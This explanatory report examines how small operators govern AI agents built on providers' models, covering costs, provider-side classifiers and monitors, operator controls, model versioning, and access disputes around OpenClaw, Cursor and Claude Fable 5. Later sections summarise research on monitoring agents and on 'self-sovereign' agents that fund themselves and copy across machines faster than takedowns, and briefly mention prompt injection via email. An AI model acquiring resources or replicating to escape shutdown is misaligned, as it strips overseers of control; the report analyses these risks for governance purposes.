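# Governing low-cost AI agents that run on another company's language model

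## Agents built on another company's model, and the controls around them

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks over many steps without a person directing each one. It can answer messages, search the web, edit files or book appointments. A small firm usually builds an agent with free software, a few pages of instructions and a model it pays to use, rather than one it trains itself. The model comes from a company such as Anthropic, which makes Claude, or OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

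The operator is the person or firm that sets up and runs the agent and is responsible for what it does. The provider is the company that trains the language model and sells access to it. The harness is the software around the model, which gives it instructions, tools, memory and a loop in which to act. OpenClaw is an open-source example. ppaolo's *OpenClaw Architecture, Explained* says that the model supplies the intelligence and OpenClaw supplies the execution environment.

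The agent's reasoning, refusals and habits therefore come from the provider's model and not from the operator, which can be called "inherited cognition". *From Craft to Constitution* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to a computer's processor because the person who builds the agent cannot modify the model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine its output. OpenAI made a partial exception by letting customers train some models further on their own examples, but it is now winding that service down and accepts no new users.

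### One message, step by step

Suppose a physiotherapy practice runs an agent on WhatsApp, and a patient writes to move her appointment from Tuesday to Thursday. The practice needed little to set this up. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* lists a key for Anthropic's API (the interface through which software sends requests to the model), a phone, some comfort with the command line, and a machine that stays on, which can be an old desktop. *Agent loop*, in OpenClaw's technical documentation, describes what happens after the patient's message arrives.

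1. The message reaches the harness, which matches it to a conversation and puts it in a queue, so that two runs cannot write to the same conversation at once.
2. The harness assembles the prompt, meaning all the text that the model will receive. It joins OpenClaw's own base prompt, descriptions of the agent's skills, the operator's files and the conversation so far, within the limits of the particular model. The operator's files are plain text that anyone can open and edit: practiceoverflow, in *The Agent Loop and Skills*, describes one for the agent's manner, one for its rules and one for things to remember. If the practice has a rule that the agent must never cancel an appointment without offering another, the rule is a line in one of these files.
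3. The harness sends the prompt to the provider. The model returns either a reply for the patient or a tool call, which is a short structured request that names a tool and its inputs: here, the booking tool, the patient's name and the new date.
4. The harness checks that the inputs have the right form, applies any blocking rules that the operator has installed, and carries out the call. Only at this point does the calendar change.
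5. The harness adds the result to the conversation and sends it all back to the model, which returns another tool call or a final reply. The harness delivers the reply and saves a record of the run.

Other harnesses work in much the same way. Strands Agents' *Agent Loop* describes the same cycle of reasoning, tool selection and tool execution.

The model only outputs text, and ordinary software acts on that text to update the calendar. That software can't interpret the request, so any interpretation happens in step 3, on the provider's machines. This includes deciding whether "Thursday" means this week or next, whether the rule about cancelling applies to a move, and whether the person writing is really the patient.

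### What "low-cost" means

Providers charge by the token, a piece of text about four characters long. They price the tokens the harness sends (input) separately from those the model produces (output). The table below gives prices for prompts of ordinary length, as listed by Anthropic's *Claude Platform* in late November 2026 and by OpenAI for its GPT-6 models in late September. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2.

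The two right-hand columns are calculated from those list prices, not taken from measured bills. One is for thirty one-hour coding sessions a month, each with 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens, as in the worked example in Anthropic's *Pricing*. The other is for an agent that checks an inbox every fifteen minutes, day and night, each time reading 20,000 tokens of instructions, memory and mail and writing 300 tokens.

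| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Thirty sessions | Inbox agent, thirty days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $40.00 | $30.00 | $495 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $20.00 | $15.00 | $248 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $10.00 | $7.50 | $124 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.38 | $6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $50.00 | $37.50 | $619 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | $7.50 | $124 |
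| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.38 | $6 |

The inbox agent does very little but costs far more than the coding sessions, because the harness sends the whole prompt again at every check. Providers reduce this cost with caching, a discount on text they have recently processed. On Opus 5.5, a cached token costs a twentieth of the normal input price. But Anthropic's standard cache lasts five minutes, so an agent that checks the inbox every fifteen minutes would miss it unless the operator paid for the one-hour version. Changing models can save more than caching. Moving the inbox agent from Opus 5.5 to Haiku 5.5 saves the operator about $240 a month, but a less capable model then makes every judgement in step 3.

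The other way to pay is by subscription. Some operators have run agents on a provider's chat product, which charges a flat monthly fee. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), eligible ChatGPT Pro and Business subscribers have also been able to claim up to $500 a month in API credits since 28 October. The full $500 is about four times what the inbox agent would cost per month on GPT-6 Sol.

So a capable agent can cost less than a phone contract, and a budget that small suggests the operator has few resources for testing. Running 200 test messages of the inbox agent's size through Opus 5.5 costs only about $17, but somebody also has to write the cases and judge the results. At two minutes a result, the judging alone takes most of a working day. An operator whose whole monthly bill is $15 has no staff for that and is unlikely to do it each time the provider changes something.

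Such an operator also has no bargaining power. Anthropic negotiates volume discounts case by case with heavy users, and offers enterprise customers custom terms and dedicated support. Everyone else pays the list price on standard terms. A large bank might ask its provider for advance notice of changes or more time before a model is retired, but the physiotherapy practice has to accept the terms offered to everyone.

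### The provider's layers

Training shapes the agent's behavior most, because it produces the model's weights. But a request also passes through several other layers on the provider's side, and the operator doesn't write any of them.

Some controls are instructions added by the model's provider. When a request includes tools, as nearly every request from an agent does, Anthropic automatically adds a system prompt that tells the model how to use them. The operator pays for these tokens, and their number varies by model, from 286 for Opus 5.5 to 496 for the older Haiku 4.5. The same operator's files therefore reach the two models with different text around them. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user accepted that instructions inserted before the first user message might stay secret, and asked only for a dated version of the model whose behaviour would not change after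 results based on it were published.

Safety classifiers are separate programs, often models themselves, that screen the main model's inputs and outputs. Related checks run while an agent is working. OpenAI introduced one, which it calls misalignment monitoring, when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It examines agent work in supported requests, and OpenAI warns developers that it can stop a conversation for review. If this happened halfway through a booking, the physiotherapy practice would see its agent stop responding.

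Routing is the software that directs each request to a machine and, in some services, to one model or another. A fallback occurs when it sends a request to a model other than the one the operator asked for. Harnesses can do this too. OpenClaw, for example, may switch to a spare model when an attempt fails in a way that makes it safe to retry, though the operator chooses that model in the settings.

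Finally, a provider's usage policy determines who may buy its model and for what purpose. For example, OpenAI supplies GPT-6 Rosalind, a model for biological research, only to organisations it has approved. A policy change can suddenly end an agent's work even if the software stays the same.

### The operator's controls

The controls on the operator's side of the connection are written instructions, tool permissions, reviewers, budgets and logs. Assurance depends on whether each one needs a language model to behave as expected. A model-dependent control does, while a model-independent control holds whatever the model outputs, because ordinary software or a person enforces it.

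| Control | Example at the practice | What has to work | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | "Never cancel without offering another appointment" | The model interprets the line as the operator meant it, and follows it | Model-dependent |
| Model as reviewer | A second model approves or denies each tool call | The second model judges as it did when the operator tried it | Model-dependent |
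| Tool permission | The agent has no payment tool | The harness withholds the tool | Model-independent |
| Blocking rule | No booking outside opening hours | The harness checks the time and refuses the call | Model-independent |
| Human approval | A receptionist confirms each cancellation | The harness waits, and the receptionist looks before clicking | Model-independent |
| Budget | A monthly spending cap | The billing software counts correctly | Model-independent |
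| Log | A saved record of every tool call | The record is complete, and somebody reads it | Model-independent |

Written instructions are the cheapest control and probably the one small operators rely on most, but they are also the most vulnerable. *Backward compatibility*, a copy of OpenAI's API reference from 2025, warns developers that the same message may work differently in different versions of a model. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November 2026, it also changed how its interface handles the field for developers' top-level instructions, and published a migration guide with recommended updates. Xu and colleagues object that TrustAgent, a research system that gives an agent a written "constitution" of safety rules to consult, relies on the agent's own probabilistic logic to enforce those rules, so anything that subverts the logic also subverts the rules.

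A model that reviews another model's actions may well catch the other model's mistakes, but the safeguard still depends on a model. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, call this the recursive problem of governing the governor. OpenAI has offered a review service of this kind since 30 October, in which a model approves or denies an agent's tool requests according to the intent of the conversation and the risk. If the agent and its reviewer both run on one provider's models, a single change at the provider can alter both on the same day.

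OpenClaw lets the operator attach a blocking rule, a small program that runs before every tool call and can refuse it. No rule that runs afterwards can lift a refusal. If the rule forbids midnight bookings, the harness will not make one, whatever argument the model produces.

Some controls can be model-dependent or model-independent, depending on how the operator builds them. "Ask me before you delete anything", written in the instructions file, is model-dependent, because it works only if the model recognises a deletion and follows the instruction. The same requirement is model-independent if the operator builds it into the harness, so that the delete tool runs only after a person clicks to approve. A model-independent control can still depend on the provider. Since July 2026 OpenAI has let customers set a hard monthly spending limit, after which its servers reject further requests. No output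 of the model can get round that limit, but OpenAI runs the software that enforces it.

Another limit of model-independent controls is that they can check a time or an amount, but not whether a message to a patient is unkind or medically wrong. Marín and Chaudhary add that rules which judge each action alone miss patterns, such as five transfers of $4,800 in a row to the same account, which may be an attempt to stay below a reporting threshold. A cap on the running total would catch that particular case, but only if someone had thought to set one. Marín and Chaudhary propose statistical monitoring of the agent's behaviour over time to catch what such rules miss. Their paper argues for the design analytically and leaves measurement of its performance to later work.

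### What a model name fixes

Each request from the harness names a model. Some names are aliases, which the provider may later point at a different version. Others are fixed identifiers for snapshots, versions that the provider promises not to retrain under the same name. The usual advice is to use a snapshot for anything that matters. Anthropic's *All models* gave this advice in 2025, and said that snapshots do not change and that developers could rely on stable performance.

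It has become hard to tell from a model's name whether it is a fixed snapshot or an alias that can move to a newer one. Anthropic's older snapshots carry a date, as in `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`, and the undated `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the latest snapshot of that model. From the 4.6 generation onwards, the undated name is itself the snapshot, and Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* calls it a common misconception that such names update automatically. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the undated `gpt-6-astra` as the default snapshot, whereas `gpt-5.6` is an alias for one model in a family of three. Another alias, `chat-latest`, follows whatever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI moved it in August, October and November 2026. OpenAI also states that it will adjust the price of two aliases in its programme for cybersecurity customers to match each new model behind the name.

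When an operator requests a snapshot, the name fixes the model's weights, but Anthropic says that the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic can all change while the name stays the same. Each of these can affect the agent's behaviour. Sampling logic turns the model's probabilities into words, so when two tool calls are almost equally likely, a small change to it can decide between them. A stricter classifier can block a message that the previous one allowed, and the router can send work to a machine that is set up differently. Anthropic describes the resulting differences as occasional and minor, and tells developers that an infrastructure update is the most likely explanation when a stable model begins to behave oddly. However, a difference that is minor across millions of requests could still matter to an operator if it affects how the agent follows one of that operator's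 rules.

Providers once promised more than fixed weights. In *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, a user of OpenAI's forum quoted the company's 2023 assurance that it would make no changes to a pinned model "that impact the outputs". That assurance covers everything between the request and the reply, not only the weights. A pinned model's name has never fixed its usage policy or retirement date.

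### Assurance claims

An assurance claim is a statement that a system is safe or compliant in some respect, together with the evidence for it and the conditions under which that evidence applies. Operators make such claims to customers, insurers and regulators, and perhaps most often to themselves. People usually focus on the statement and often leave the conditions unwritten.

A bookkeeper might build an agent on GPT-6 Sol the day after its release on 22 September 2026, photograph 400 receipts, run them through the agent, and find that it reads the total correctly on 392. She would conclude from this test that the agent gets 98 per cent of receipts right. If someone asked what this figure depends on, she would probably mention the language of the receipts, the quality of the photographs and the wording of her instructions. She would be less likely to mention that the model must stay the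 same, because she has no plan to change it.

The bookkeeper is invented, but the following update was real. On 25 September OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had made GPT-6 Sol and the smaller Luna worse at understanding images. Both models kept their names, and OpenAI advised customers whose work involved images to rerun their evaluations. The fix very likely improved the bookkeeper's agent, but her 98 per cent result now describes a system she can no longer use. If she had written instructions to work around the old errors, she does not know how they affect the repaired model. Her claim was conditional on using the same model. That condition still held if it meant only the same name, but her test had measured the behaviour of the whole served system, which had changed. She was fortunate that OpenAI announced the change. A silent update, one that the provider does not publicly tie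 to a named version and date, would have given her no reason to retest.

The dependency problem is that the operator answers for the agent, while the provider controls the model on which much of the agent's conduct depends and can change, reroute, reprice, restrict or withdraw it. Marín and Chaudhary list model updates among the ways an agent's behaviour can shift with no change to its code, and the operator's model-dependent controls can shift too. The provider sometimes gives notice and renames the model, but sometimes keeps the old name for a system that behaves differently. The operator's evidence is only as recent as the last tests. How much of an assurance claim still holds after such a change may depend on which layer changed, whether anyone outside the provider could have noticed, and how many of the controls behind the claim relied on the model.

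## OpenClaw and Cursor: changes in price and access

A provider can change how an agent behaves without changing the model. If the provider raises the price or stops selling to a certain kind of customer, the operator may have to switch to another model, which then interprets the operator's instructions. This happened to OpenClaw's users in 2026 and nearly happened to Cursor's users.

### OpenClaw on a flat monthly fee

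The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw, a side project then called Clawdbot, in November 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026), he wanted to see what would happen if a language model had lasting memory, tools and access to messaging apps. He renamed it in late January 2026, after Anthropic objected that the name sounded like "Claude", and again three days later. By 2 March it had 247,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenClaw worked with several companies' models, but according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers*, Steinberger had built it around Claude and Anthropic probably handled most of its traffic.

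Many users connected OpenClaw to a Claude subscription instead of paying by the token. They logged in with their existing Claude chat accounts, and OpenClaw used the plan's allowance. The Max plan cost $200 a month. Anthropic had priced it for a person who types a question and reads the answer, but an agent can send requests day and night.

The Next Web puts the number of OpenClaw instances at more than 135,000, and the cost of a busy one at $1,000 to $5,000 a day in API prices. It also reports analysts' estimate that heavy users would have paid more than five times as much at API prices as they did on the plan. These figures are hard to reconcile, since $1,000 a day is $30,000 a month, or 150 times the price of the plan. The daily figures probably describe extreme cases. On either estimate, Anthropic was selling capacity to agents far below its list price.

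### The cut-off in April 2026

Anthropic ended this arrangement in April, when its Pro and Max subscriptions stopped covering use through OpenClaw. It said it would extend the restriction to all third-party harnesses within weeks. The Next Web dates the change to 4 April, and The Decoder to noon Pacific time on 5 April. The Next Web also reported the announcement on 4 April, which suggests that subscribers had very little time to prepare.

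Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's own coding agent, Claude Code, said the reason was capacity. He said that demand had grown, that third-party tools used the subscriptions in ways Anthropic had not planned for, and that the company was giving priority to customers of its own products and its API. Steinberger accused Anthropic of copying popular features from OpenClaw and then locking out open source. He was not neutral, since he had joined OpenAI in February, but Anthropic did keep Claude Code in the subscriptions. On the other hand, The Decoder reports that Cherny himself contributed changes to OpenClaw that made better use of caching, which reduces both the user's bill and the load on Anthropic. Both explanations may be partly right, since a company short of capacity has to choose whom to serve and will tend to choose the customers of its own products.

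Steinberger said that he and the investor Dave Morin had tried to talk Anthropic out of the change but only managed to delay it by a week. If so, two well-connected people knew about the change well before it took effect and had access to Anthropic that an ordinary subscriber did not.

Subscribers could still use OpenClaw with Claude if they bought "extra usage" beyond their plan or supplied an API key and paid list prices. Anthropic gave them a one-time credit worth a month's fee, discounts of up to 30 per cent on usage bought in advance, and refunds on request. Some users, those hit hardest, reported that their costs rose 10 to 50 times, or to between $2,000 and $10,000 a month for someone on a $200 plan. The inbox agent described earlier would have cost about $186 a month on Claude Sonnet 4.6, slightly less than the Max plan, at the April price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per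 million output tokens.

Token prices have fallen since then, and Sonnet 5.5 costs a third less than Sonnet 4.6 did in April. OpenAI's monthly API credits also help some ChatGPT subscribers who run agents.

Google also blocked OpenClaw users, apparently without warning. In *Gemini API Access Disabled (403 ToS) After Using OpenClaw Agent*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users describe losing access after they connected OpenClaw through their login for Antigravity, Google's coding tool. One was paying $250 a month and could still chat with Gemini in a browser, but could no longer reach it from other software. Another posted a transcript in which a Google support agent said OpenClaw was allowed. A third suggested the support agent had overlooked that Google allowed outside tools to use an API key, but not the login token from a subscription.

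A user later posted a notice that Google was automatically lifting the bans on all affected accounts. The notice did not mention whether subscribers could now use OpenClaw, and the next person in the thread asked about this. These are users' own reports, though they agree about the error and its cause. One user complained that Anthropic had no objection to the same practice, and Anthropic's restriction followed in April. An operator who relies on a practice the provider merely tolerates can lose it without any change to the written terms.

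### How a price change becomes a safety change

Suppose a letting agency runs an agent on a $200 subscription. The agent checks three inboxes every fifteen minutes, answers tenants and passes repair requests to contractors. The provider then moves the agency to token prices. Its monthly bill is now

cost = n × (t_in × p_in + t_out × p_out)

where n is the number of checks in a month, t_in and t_out are the tokens the model reads and writes at each check, and p_in and p_out are the prices per token. Three inboxes make 8,640 checks in thirty days. If each check uses 20,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens, the agent costs $743 a month on Claude Opus 5.5 at late November prices. The agency still has only $200, so it has to reduce something in the formula.

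| What the agency changes | Monthly cost | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $743 | None |
| Checks each inbox every 56 minutes | $199 | An urgent message can wait almost an hour |
| Cuts the prompt from 20,000 to 4,300 tokens | $200 | The model no longer sees most of the rules, history or mail it used to read |
| Moves to Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $372 | A different model interprets the rules, and the agent is still over budget |
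| Moves to Claude Haiku 5.5 | $19 | A much cheaper model interprets the rules |

Moving to Haiku is the easiest choice because it saves the most money, keeps the timetable and the prompt as they were, and only requires the agency to edit one line in the settings. But it has the least predictable effect on the agent's conduct. The agency can't work out how a different model will interpret its rules, whereas it can calculate how long a message will wait if the agent checks less often.

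An operator usually writes an agent's instructions by correcting its mistakes. The agency adds a line when the agent gets something wrong, so after a few months the file is largely a record of one model's errors and leaves out what that model got right. For example, the agency may have told the agent to promise a repair date only if the contractor has confirmed it. When a contractor wrote "should be able to do Tuesday", the old model treated the date as unconfirmed, so the agency never noticed that the rule needed interpretation. A new model might treat the same message as a confirmation and tell the tenant to stay at home on Tuesday.

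If one check in twenty involves a repair date, the rule applies 432 times a month. Suppose the old model breaks it in 0.5 per cent of those cases and the new one in 2 per cent (both rates are invented). Switching would then save the agency $724 but increase its false promises from about two a month to about nine. If the agency first tried the new model on fifty sample messages, it would still have a 36 per cent chance of seeing no failures.

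A control that does not depend on the model would still work after the switch. If the harness blocked any repair date that the contractor had not entered in the calendar, it would do so with either model. The agency's assurance claim about repair dates therefore depends much more on its budget if a written instruction enforces the rule than if the harness does.

### Windsurf and Cursor

Operators can also lose access to a model because of a dispute between companies. Providers sell models to firms that compete with them, or that a competitor may soon own.

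In June 2025 Anthropic cut back direct access to Claude for Windsurf, a company that sold an AI coding assistant, amid reports that OpenAI might buy it. Hetzscholdt (2026) writes in *AI providers have already used their control over access* that Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan publicly named the possible purchase as a major reason. Windsurf's users had done nothing to cause the cutback, and the purchase had not happened. Two months later Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API because it believed OpenAI had broken a rule against using the service to build a competing product. Hetzscholdt's essay carries the byline "By ChatGPT-6", so its details need more caution than a news report's.

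The dispute over Cursor is better documented. Cursor is a code editor with built-in agents, and it offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as well as its own. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the company on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later OpenAI notified SpaceX that it intended to end its contract to supply Cursor.

OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* proposed to stop supplying Cursor with models on 12 November, 76 days after the announcement, and said Cursor would not get any future models. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. It claimed that Twitter had broken a contract with it after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company, xAI, had violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI are now both part of SpaceX. OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave it a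 limited period in which to cancel after a change of ownership, and OpenAI described the 76 days as the longest notice the contract allowed.

Developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in the editor by paying for their own API keys. But *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) lists what such a key did not cover: code completion, automatic model selection, background agents, scheduled automations, the command-line tool and the interface for other software. Many of these features run without a person watching. Unattended agents would therefore have had to switch models, even if developers working in the editor kept using OpenAI's.

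In the end OpenAI did not cut Cursor off. On 12 November it extended its supply of models without setting a new deadline (Clubic, *OpenAI fait volte-face*). SpaceX renamed Cursor Grok Build at the end of the month. On 2 December the companies announced a new agreement. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as covering the whole GPT-6 family, including the Astra model that OpenAI had specifically worried about in August. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that the agreement contains stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's models and outputs, and that neither company disclosed financial terms. OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. Clubic reports unconfirmed speculation that it wanted the revenue before its stock market listing.

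The announcement still caused problems for users. A team that moved its agents to another provider in October had to retest them, although the cut-off never came, while a team that waited had no date to plan around between 12 November and 2 December. Neither team was a party to the contract that let OpenAI cancel, and because it was a custom agreement, they probably could not read it. Cursor was better protected because it had several other suppliers, and its co-founder Michael Truell put OpenAI's share of user traffic at about 5 per cent.

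### OpenAI's approval rule for routing services

One way to avoid depending on a single provider is to use a routing service, a company that passes requests to many models. OpenRouter's *Documentation* describes a single interface to over 300 models. In October 2026, news outlets reported that such services would soon need OpenAI's permission to offer its models.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) confirm the reports. Since 20 November, anyone who runs a "model-access intermediary platform", or another service that gives third parties direct access to OpenAI's models, has needed OpenAI's "prior review and approval". An application does not need approval merely because it uses an OpenAI model to power its own features. It must still follow the rest of the policies, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) points out.

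The letting agency therefore needs no approval for its agent, but a routing service it uses does. A company that hosts OpenClaw for other firms is harder to classify, because the policies do not define "directly". It looks like an application if its customers only see a booking assistant, but more like an intermediary if they can pick a model and send it whatever they like. Some services may already have permission, because OpenAI's *We’re updating our Usage Policies* states that existing agreements continue to apply.

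Approved partners must also use safeguards that match OpenAI's own, investigate violations and coordinate enforcement with OpenAI, according to a company statement cited in a Chinese news report, 东方财富网's *OpenAI更新使用政策，模型路由器、AI网关提供访问权限前需经审批* (2026). These duties could make routing services safer to use, but they also give OpenAI some influence over services that operators use partly to depend less on companies like OpenAI.

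The same policies affect some operators directly, because they prohibit automating high-stakes actions without human review in areas that include housing and medicine. If the letting agency wanted its agent to reject tenants' applications, it would have to have a person review the decisions, however its requests reached an OpenAI model.

### What the usual remedies leave untested

The simplest remedy is to hold accounts with several providers. If one of them raises its prices, bans a harness or has an outage, the operator can move the agent to another. The extra account costs almost nothing, since providers charge by the token. The main drawback is the extra testing, because the letting agency would need evidence that every written rule works with both models. If a second model reviews the agent's tool calls and also has a spare, there are four combinations to test. The agency will probably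 test the main combination and assume that the others work. It would then rely on its least tested combination during an outage or a dispute, when its staff are already busy.

Popular AI recommends treating models as replaceable and keeping anything meant to last outside them. Instruction files, tests and source code are easy to move between providers, while memory stored in an account and automations built on one platform are not. This is good advice for keeping software running, but it does less for safety because the same instruction file can produce different behaviour with a new model. The tests are the most valuable thing to carry over, provided the operator runs them again after the switch.

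A routing service makes switching even easier, because the harness only has to connect to one interface, but the operator's messages then pass through more companies. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that researchers at the security firm Dragos sent about two million prompts through AI hosting companies between July and November 2026. Each prompt contained a web link or a set of login credentials that existed nowhere else, so anyone who used one must have read that prompt. People used the planted cloud-computing keys to make tens of thousands of calls. Some of the exposed prompts carried a "zero data retention" flag, which is supposed to stop a host from keeping them.

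OpenRouter said nobody had breached its own systems. It removed three hosting companies and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (the addresses at which hosts serve models) until they pass new checks. Network Security Magazine reports that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos named the three companies, but IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商*, relaying an article from the security site BleepingComputer, names them as Together AI, Phala and Novita.

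IT之家 also describes a fault at Novita that was unrelated to theft. From 28 May to 11 November, a configuration error forwarded some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own service, so some operators' requests went to a company they had not chosen. The letting agency could reduce this risk by naming the hosts it accepts instead of using the default pool, but it would still depend on those hosts not to forward its requests elsewhere.

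An operator can most fully avoid depending on another company's model by using an open-weight model, whose parameters it can download and run on its own machines. Nobody can reprice or withdraw a copy the operator already has, and the model changes only if the operator changes it. Tenants' messages also stay on the operator's machines. Network Security Magazine recommends this option for the most sensitive data. However, the operator has to buy or rent suitable hardware, keep it secure and repair it when it fails, which is a heavy burden for a firm that chose an agent because it was cheap.

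Like any other change of model, the move invalidates the old tests of written instructions. It also removes the provider's other layers of protection. If a classifier on the provider's side used to block certain malicious emails, the operator may never have known about it and may not think to replace it. Once the agency has retested, however, its test results should stay valid longer than they would with a hosted model.

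### The case for depending on a provider

Dependence on another company's model could plausibly make agents safer. A firm with a small budget won't monitor its agent around the clock, but the provider can do some of that monitoring for all its customers at once.

The history of OpenAI's rules supports this. The change log in its *Usage policies* shows that until November 2022 developers had to register their applications with the company. OpenAI then dropped the requirement and said it would look for violations through automated and manual monitoring. Anyone can now launch an agent in an afternoon without asking permission, partly because the provider can see what the agent does later. OpenAI may have brought approval back for intermediaries because a provider can't easily tell users apart when thousands of them reach a model through one company's account.

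A provider can also see patterns that no single operator could. In July 2026 OpenAI detected a coordinated attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which a model produces before its answer and OpenAI does not show to users. Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026) relays the company's account that more than 4,000 accounts sent 16,000 suspicious requests on 24 and 25 July. That is about four requests per account, too few to look suspicious in any one customer's logs. OpenAI traced a related group of more than 15,000 users, stopped the activity by 28 July and shared its findings with other developers. The case shows that a provider can find and stop a large coordinated campaign within days. However, the figures come from OpenAI, and the campaign threatened its own commercial interests, so its response does not prove that it would act as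 quickly to protect somebody's tenants.

Central control also makes flaws easier to fix. When OpenAI fixed the image-encoding bug in GPT-6 Sol in September, every customer got the fix without installing anything. If somebody discovers wording that makes a popular hosted model obey instructions hidden in an email, the provider can add a filter for everyone. If the 135,000 OpenClaw instances each ran their own copy of a model, every operator would have to hear about the problem and act on it, and many wouldn't.

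A provider can stop a harmful agent by revoking the API key, even if the operator is asleep, careless or malicious.

A provider enforces its own rules, not the operator's, which weakens this argument. OpenAI looks for fraud, weapons development and attempts to copy its models. It does not know that the letting agency has promised to confirm repair dates. A provider can cut off a harmful agent, but Anthropic used the same power against Windsurf, and Google used it against people who were automating their own chores. A government order to withdraw a model may also force a provider to use it. Dependence on a provider therefore protects outsiders from the agent better than it protects the operator's promises about the agent. An operator could reasonably want to keep the provider's monitoring and still ask for notice before a cut-off, which is partly a matter for the contract.

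### Agents that no single party can stop

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, consider what would happen if nobody held that power. They define a self-sovereign agent as a lasting AI system that can obtain the resources it needs to keep running and can plan and act without continuing human involvement. They describe four levels of progress toward such an agent.

At Level 1 a person supplies the accounts, computing power and money. Every agent discussed so far is at this level, and somebody can easily stop it by ending the process or revoking its credentials. At Level 2 the agent's expected revenue at least equals its operating costs, a condition Qu and colleagues write as E[R] ≥ C_op. Those costs are model use, tools, computing, transaction fees and failed attempts. The agent still runs in one place, so whoever controls that machine or account can shut it down.

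At Level 3, the agent rents new machines and copies itself onto them. It persists if new copies start faster than others can remove them (λ_spawn > λ_takedown). If ten copies appear each day and hosting companies find and delete eight, the total grows by two a day. A Level 4 agent can also rewrite its own methods when platforms change their defences.

A single company can end the harm from a Level 1 agent, but stopping a Level 3 agent requires many companies, perhaps in different countries, to act faster than the agent copies itself. Courts have a similar problem, because an order to halt or pay compensation has to be directed at someone. Qu and colleagues suggest that courts could freeze or seize the agent's funds, and that the people who enabled or profited from the agent should remain liable.

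No fully self-sovereign agent exists yet, and the evidence that one could support itself is thin. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that earned about $200 in a week from more than 2,000 automatically written blog posts, and a model that costs roughly a dollar an hour to run, or about $168 a week. The agent would have broken even if it had no other costs and the income continued, but one good week is little evidence of either. In a 2025 benchmark they also cite, agents completed only 2.5 per cent of realistic freelance projects, though models have improved a great deal since. Existing partly independent agents mostly depend on a single source of income, usually the sale of novelty cryptocurrencies.

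Qu and colleagues argue that cloud companies and governments could not simply prevent such agents. Central control "affects prevalence, not existence", they write, because an agent can spread across providers and pay from a wallet that no bank controls. This is probably right for an agent that runs an open-weight model, but it is less convincing for one that needs the strongest commercial models. Qu and colleagues name OpenRouter as a place where an agent could buy model access with cryptocurrency, and OpenAI's approval rule now covers that kind of service. It is harder for an agent to go undetected on an approved router that has to investigate violations than on an unapproved one, even if the approved router can't catch everything.

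They also argue that developers have a good commercial reason to build self-sovereign agents, since much of the risk to a deployed agent comes from suspended accounts, usage limits and policy changes. OpenClaw's users faced these risks in April and Cursor's in August. The letting agency would not create a self-sovereign agent by running an open-weight model in its office, because it could still switch off the machine. But the agency would become the only party that routinely watches the agent and can stop it, so it would need someone who can be reached at night and a way to cut off the agent's email access without going through the model.

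## Claude Fable 5: rerouted requests, a recall and a changed return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, withdrew it on 12 June and brought it back on 1 July. Developers requested it as `claude-fable-5` both before and after the withdrawal, but the service behind that name changed. At first, some requests went to another model and a few got deliberately weakened answers. Then every request failed for more than two weeks, until the model returned with stricter filters.

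Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5 but different safeguards. Anthropic supplied Mythos 5 only to selected security partners because it is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. None of the June changes required Anthropic to retrain the model.

### Requests that Opus 4.8 answered

Fable 5 launched with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a competing model on another model's outputs). When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, could answer it instead. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in under 5 per cent of sessions on average, and that users would be told each time. It also admitted that it had set the classifiers cautiously and that they would catch harmless requests. The biology and chemistry classifiers covered most requests on those subjects.

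Anthropic handled flagged requests differently depending on how the operator reached the model. Its *System Card* (2026), the document on testing and safeguards published with the model, describes three arrangements. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 automatically answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Through the API, the classifier blocked the request, and no other model answered unless the developer had set up a fallback. In some other Anthropic interfaces, the fallback was automatic and developers could not change it.

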